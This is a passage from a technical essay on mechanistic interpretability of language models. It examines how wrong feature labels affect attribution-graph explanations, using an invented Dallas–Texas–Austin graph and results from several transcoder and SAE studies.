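The model's score was the best of 20 attempts, and a language model did the scoring, so the output result overstates the labeling model's advantage. The results also varied between groups. For the outputs of "Texas", both scored high, the human at 0.951 and the model at 0.997. For the inputs of "say Austin", the human scored 0.665 and the model only 0.437.

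Removing whole clusters gave a more direct check. Llama normally answers the Dallas prompt with "Austin" at 96.5%:

| Cluster removed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

These effects match the labels, and the first is especially convincing because the model still gets as far as the state. Removing most other clusters changed little, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about their labels.

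### An important cluster with a misleading label

The final labels are less reliable than the descriptions behind them. Arora and colleagues list two sets of labels for the same Llama clusters, and some differ considerably. One cluster is labeled "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other. Another is labeled either "not[factual city answers]" or "not[Phoenix Arizona]". On a prompt about Dallas, a reader would probably treat the general label as relevant and ignore the specific one.

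The clearest example is a cluster in a larger model, Qwen3 32B, labeled "Sacramento S-capitals", which seems to have nothing to do with Texas. Removing most clusters left "Austin" at over 99% on the Dallas prompt, but removing this one cut it to 1.0%. Arora and colleagues describe it in their text as a broad cluster for capitals, which fits the result much better. The labeling model was instructed to write distinctive labels that mention concrete places, which may have contributed to the problem. In a separate study of prompts that led Llama to give harmful medical advice, steering some clusters had effects that conflicted with their labels.

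On arithmetic, ADAG produced more informative labels than the method of Patel and colleagues, probably because it compared each neuron's role across 10,000 sums. One cluster involved in 18 + 24 has the label "sums near 42", which is still too narrow because the cluster is also active when the sum is about 140. The label "last two digits near 40" would cover both cases.

The label is also hard to test by intervention. Arora and colleagues removed or doubled each cluster in the circuit for 18 + 24, and none of these changes altered the answer. When they removed the cluster labeled "sums near 42", the probability of "42" was still 93.8%. Several clusters may have overlapping effects, in which case an analyst would have to change them together to test whether the label describes something the model uses.

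*Circuit Oracle* (2026) gives an AI agent tools for reading attribution graphs and, on some tasks, for steering features, so such an agent could test a doubtful label before relying on it. The paper evaluates the agent on practical tasks, such as finding irrelevant features that a classifier depends on, and the agent matched or outperformed specialised methods that do not use the graph.

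## Where in a circuit a wrong label matters most

An attribution graph can have hundreds of features, and intervening on them takes time. An analyst who can test only a few labels has to decide which mistakes would change the explanation. Node influence, which measures how much of the output's attribution passes through a node, is not a sufficient guide, because a wrong label on a high-influence node can leave the explanation mostly unchanged.

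### An invented graph for Dallas

The following graph is invented. Its shape follows Claude's graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas", but it has only five nodes and round numbers. Each number is the fraction of a node's input that comes from the named source.

| Node | Sources of its input |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 0.5 "say Austin", 0.2 "Texas", 0.2 "say a capital", 0.1 "Dallas" |
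| "say Austin" | 0.6 "Texas", 0.4 "say a capital" |
| "Texas" | 1.0 "Dallas" |
| "say a capital" | 1.0 "capital" |

To find a node's influence, take its direct edge to the output. Then, for every node it feeds, add the fraction it supplies multiplied by that node's own influence:

- "say Austin": 0.5
- "Texas": 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5
- "say a capital": 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4
- "Dallas": 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.6
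- "capital": 1 × 0.4 = 0.4

Every path in this graph starts at either "Dallas" or "capital", so their shares add up to 1. Of the 0.6 that starts at "Dallas", 0.5 passes through "Texas" and 0.1 takes the shortcut.

### Relabeling each node in turn

The "Dallas" features have the most influence, but a wrong label on them is easy to notice. They fire on the word "Dallas", so a label such as "Houston" would clash with the prompt. An analyst might also label the "capital" features "money to invest", but the rest of the sentence rules out that meaning.

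At the output end of the graph, the model's answer provides a check on the "say Austin" label. If those features turned out to promote Texan place names in general, the last step would be less specific, but the model would still get from Dallas to Texas. Mislabeling the "say a capital" features would matter more. If they only meant "say a city", the step from Dallas to Texas would still hold, but the graph would no longer explain why the answer is Austin and not Houston.

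"Texas" has the same influence as "say Austin" and less than "Dallas". But the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so an analyst can't catch a wrong label by comparing it with either. If the features stand for things associated with Austin, the 0.5 of influence attributed to the state passes through that association instead, and the two-step claim no longer holds. An analyst who checked labels in order of influence would start with "Dallas", where a mistake matters least.

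The swaps in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) fit this pattern. Input features did worst, and the most influential features rarely produced "Austin", even when their total influence was up to about three times that of the labeled features.

### "Texas" as five features

A supernode usually contains several features. Suppose "Texas" consists of five equal ones. Each supplies 0.04 of the output's input and 0.12 of the input to "say Austin", so its influence is

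0.04 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.10

If one of the five features actually represents Austin, 0.4 of the influence still passes through features that represent Texas, so the two-step claim holds.

This protection depends on the labeling errors being independent. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is under 1%. But the same analyst usually labels all five from the same kind of examples, already expecting to find Texas. If the labels are either all right or all wrong, the risk stays at 10%.

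Splitting can also make a step disappear. The pruning rule of Ameisen and colleagues ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined influence is at most 80% of the total. The influences in this graph sum to 2.4, and the four other nodes account for 1.9, or 79%. Adding even one of the five "Texas" features would bring that to 83%, so the rule drops all five, although it would have kept a single "Texas" node. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the cutoff would rarely exclude exactly the features of one step, but pruning is still more likely to remove a step made of many small features than one large feature.

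### What makes a wrong label costly

The example and the documented cases suggest that a wrong label does more damage under five conditions:

1. The label decides between rival explanations.
2. No other node carries the same step.
3. The node suppresses something or acts as a gate.
4. The node's meaning lies mainly in what it makes the model say.
5. People reuse the label on other prompts.

The first condition explains why the label of Claude's "rabbit" features matters so much, since that label determines whether the circuit shows planning or improvisation. Widening the label of the 6-plus-9 feature, by contrast, did not change the explanation of how the model computes 36 + 59. An experiment can also make the choice of label irrelevant. The label "cryptographic keys" made the interference explanation attractive, but the result of removing the feature would have counted against that explanation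 under any label.

The acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues illustrates the second condition. The model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The group "say D_" has six features, but "say _A" has only one, so a wrong label on that feature would remove the whole step. When the researchers reversed the activation of "say _A", the output hardly changed. They saw an effect only at five times that strength, so the step that depended on a single feature also had the weakest support from the standard test.

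Redundancy can also hide mistakes, as in Llama's circuit for 18 + 24, where changing one cluster at a time never altered the answer.

The cases are a biased sample for testing any of these conditions, because researchers are more likely to report a relabeling that changed something. A better test would be to corrupt one label at a time in circuits with well-established labels, and measure how often the explanation then predicts the wrong result for an intervention. Shuffling the human labels on the Dallas graph, which made every swap fail, was similar to this test, but it moved all the labels at once.

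### Features that hold a word back

Lindsey and colleagues found a late-layer feature that fires just before "Austin" yet makes that word less likely, and a similar one for "rabbit" in the poem about the carrot. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but do not know why they are prominent only in late layers.

Suppressing a word that is probably right can pay off in training. To take invented numbers, suppose "Austin" comes next 80% of the time in some type of sentence, another word comes next in the remaining cases, and the earlier layers have raised the probability of "Austin" to 98%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. On average it is

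−0.8 × ln(0.98) − 0.2 × ln(0.02) = 0.80

At a probability of 80%, the average penalty is only 0.50. A late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" by about 2.5 corrects the probability to this level.

The feature for "rabbit" lowers the probability of "rabbit" but raises the probabilities of "ra" and "bit", so it could be shifting probability to another way of spelling the same word. The label "lowers confidence in 'rabbit'" may therefore be too broad.

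In the invented graph, suppose "say Austin" actually suppresses the word. Its edge to the output is then −0.5, but its influence is still 0.5 because the calculation drops the sign. The mistake also changes the interpretation of the nodes that feed it. With the signs restored, the total effect of "Texas" is

0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1

so "Texas" now works slightly against the answer. An analyst would notice an error this large, since a suppressor of −0.5 cancels everything else that favours "Austin" in this graph. A weaker suppressor is easier to miss.

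A gate is even harder to check because it works by keeping other features inactive, and an attribution graph normally shows only active features. In Claude, "known answer" features suppress "can't answer" features. To find the suppressed features, the Anthropic researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan and the unknown Michael Batkin and looked at features active on at least one of them. An analyst with only the Jordan graph wouldn't see what the gate suppresses and could mislabel it.

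### Describing a feature by what it promotes

Top-activating examples show what turns a feature on, which is often the less important half of an output feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on such examples with two kinds based on outputs:

- **Vocabulary projection** applies the model's final step, which turns its internal state into word scores, directly to the feature's direction. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
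- **Token change** sets the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model describes the result in the same way.

The researchers tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and, separately, two random features while the model being studied wrote text. A language model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

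Descriptions based on examples did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test. For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the output scores were 49.2% for examples, 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. Combining the evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. Although 49.2% is well above chance, about half of the ordinary, example-based descriptions failed to identify what their feature does.

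The researchers also compared the two kinds of description for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features, and for another 23 the output description was a more general version of the other. For a further 23, each description captured a different part of the meaning. One feature in the study fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The descriptions of the remaining 13 features had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

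*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by scoring Gemma-2 features separately for their inputs and outputs. Features with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept. The analysis covers only features in the residual stream.

Output-based descriptions would probably have prevented a mistake like labeling a "say Austin" feature "central Texas landmarks". They are less reliable for preventing sign errors, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish between words that a feature promotes and words that it suppresses. Vocabulary projection also works less well in early layers, probably because features there affect the output mainly through later features.

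### A label that moves to another prompt

The "Texas" feature that responds to law and government shows the risk of reusing a label. An analyst who kept the label from the Dallas graph when studying a question about which Texas court hears criminal appeals might look elsewhere for the step that supplied the legal topic. Lindsey and colleagues still consider such a feature interpretable, because its meaning stays the same while different facets of it become relevant.

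In a more extreme example, from the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the name. That grouping makes sense for a prompt that has nothing to do with synergy. But if a public catalogue labeled the feature "Michael Jordan", the label would be wrong for some of the text that activates it most. Conversely, researchers applied the catalogue label "cryptographic keys" to sentences about handing someone the keys.

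### What constrained patching can confirm

Interventions can reveal some wrong labels, but the most common method is designed in a way that always confirms certain effects. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers. If researchers added each contribution while the model ran, the change at layer 2 would already affect what layer 3 computes, so adding the feature's contribution to layer 3 as well would count part of the effect twice.

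Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They run the model normally and record its MLP outputs.
2. They change the feature's contribution to these outputs over a chosen range of layers.
3. They hold the MLP outputs in that range at the changed values and let the later layers respond freely.

The change cannot affect MLP layers within the range. If attention is also frozen, a feature that reads from the end of the range receives exactly the direct effect predicted by its edge in the graph.

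In the invented graph, "Dallas" is in layer 2, "Texas" in layer 8 and "say Austin" in layer 15. If the range ends at layer 8, suppressing "Dallas" has to weaken "Texas", because the intervention repeats the calculation behind the edge. That drop would occur whatever label "Texas" had, so the test is whether weakening "Texas" then weakens "say Austin" and changes the answer. If the range extended to layer 15, the experiment could not test this path, because the fixed outputs would stop the change in "Texas" from reaching "say Austin".

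A graph also predicts the informative effects less well. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, though effects guaranteed by construction may account for some of that agreement. The researchers also made the same changes in the prompt-specific replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, and the differences grew with each layer after that.

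Even a change in the model's output supports a label only if a rival label predicts a different result. When "California" replaced "Texas", both labels predicted the same result.

### The same circuit in Llama's neurons

Published conclusions are arguably more reliable than the individual labels behind them, because supernodes often contain several features and researchers test these groups on the original model. An independent replication should also expose an explanation that depends on one lucky label.

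In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replicated the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons, with no transcoder. From the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the output score, they selected 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when "Texas" was suppressed, the model answered with the capitals of other states.

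Several descriptions fit their groups badly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has the description 'words ending in "un"'. The groups still behaved as expected, which is consistent with the argument from redundancy.

However, the replication is less independent than it looks. The researchers already knew the six groups from the Claude study when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, and they picked a steering strength for each group. The other "Dallas" neuron responds to various places in Texas, so it could just as well have gone in the "Texas" group. This matters because the two-step claim depends on distinguishing the city from the state.

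The study also found an important neuron with little backup. It belongs to the "say a capital" group, but its automatic description is based on its input, the word "is" in text about state capitals. An analyst could dismiss that as grammar. Yet steering this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about capitals. Redundancy in one part of a circuit therefore does not protect every step.

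### Features that the model may not have

Even an accurate label can mislead if the feature has no counterpart in the original model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a model that computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. A transcoder trained on varied lists learns to do the same.

Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature that fires on this list and outputs all of it. This reduces activity, because one feature is active instead of three. Both the feature's examples and its output would support the label "the list 1, 1, 1", but the original model has no such feature. In a graph, it would look as if the model had memorised the list.

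The difference appears when one number changes. Suppose, with invented settings, that the special feature's activation is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, and that it writes this value in all three places. For (1, 1, 1), it gives the right answer. For (0.9, 1, 1), the sum is 2.9, so it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original model gives (0.9, 1, 1). Olah found that training the transcoder to match how the model's outputs respond to small changes removed the special feature in this example. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and the method may not work as well on real models.

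*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same concern about the Texas swap, since a transcoder can match the original model's outputs through a different mechanism. The swap changes the original model's answer, so the "Texas" direction does affect that model, but this doesn't show that the model uses it as a separate step.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for unfaithful features in 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if it closely matches a single neuron in what it reads and what it writes. Neuron features respond to small changes much as the original MLP does, while other features mostly do not. They also tend to reappear in transcoders retrained from a different random seed. In one series of transcoders of different sizes,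 between 89% and 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second run. For other features, the share was about 9% in the smallest transcoder (32,000 features) and about 1% in the largest (a million features).

In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders. They made up at most a third of the nodes in early layers, and less after stricter pruning. A late "say Austin" feature is therefore more likely than an early-layer feature to correspond to a unit of the original model.

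The other features can still respond to real patterns in text. In a search for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the transcoder had one that fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. "Fires on this phrase" can be an accurate label for such a feature, even if the model does not compute with it in the way the graph suggests.

### Removing one feature can change which others are active

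An intervention can also activate features outside the graph, which had no label when the analyst predicted the result. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs, which keep only the highest-scoring features at each token. For example, the SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two features with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.49. If an intervention raises the third score by just 0.02, to 0.51, that feature's activation jumps from 0 to 0.51 and the second feature's activation drops from 0.50 to 0. A standard attribution graph doesn't show this switch because it keeps the original selection.

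In five public pairs of SAEs from neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change in activations, measured by squared size. On one pair, the standard graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where an error of 1 is no better than predicting no change. When Li updated all the scores and selected the features again, the error fell to 0.121.

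These figures depend on the strength of the intervention and the type of SAE. Reducing a feature by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. Amplifying it fourfold changed the selection in at least 95% of cases, which is a reason to be cautious about strong steering. In an SAE that keeps every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the change. Claude's transcoder uses a threshold for each feature, so its features can jump as well, but Li did not measure this type.

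The new features mattered much less for the model's answer. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, they accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the choice of verb. Li's corrected graph predicted this effect with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The switching features exaggerate the real change in the model, and a change in the part the SAE fails to reproduce cancels the excess. An explanation can therefore be wrong about which labeled features switch on after an intervention and still predict the model's answer fairly well.
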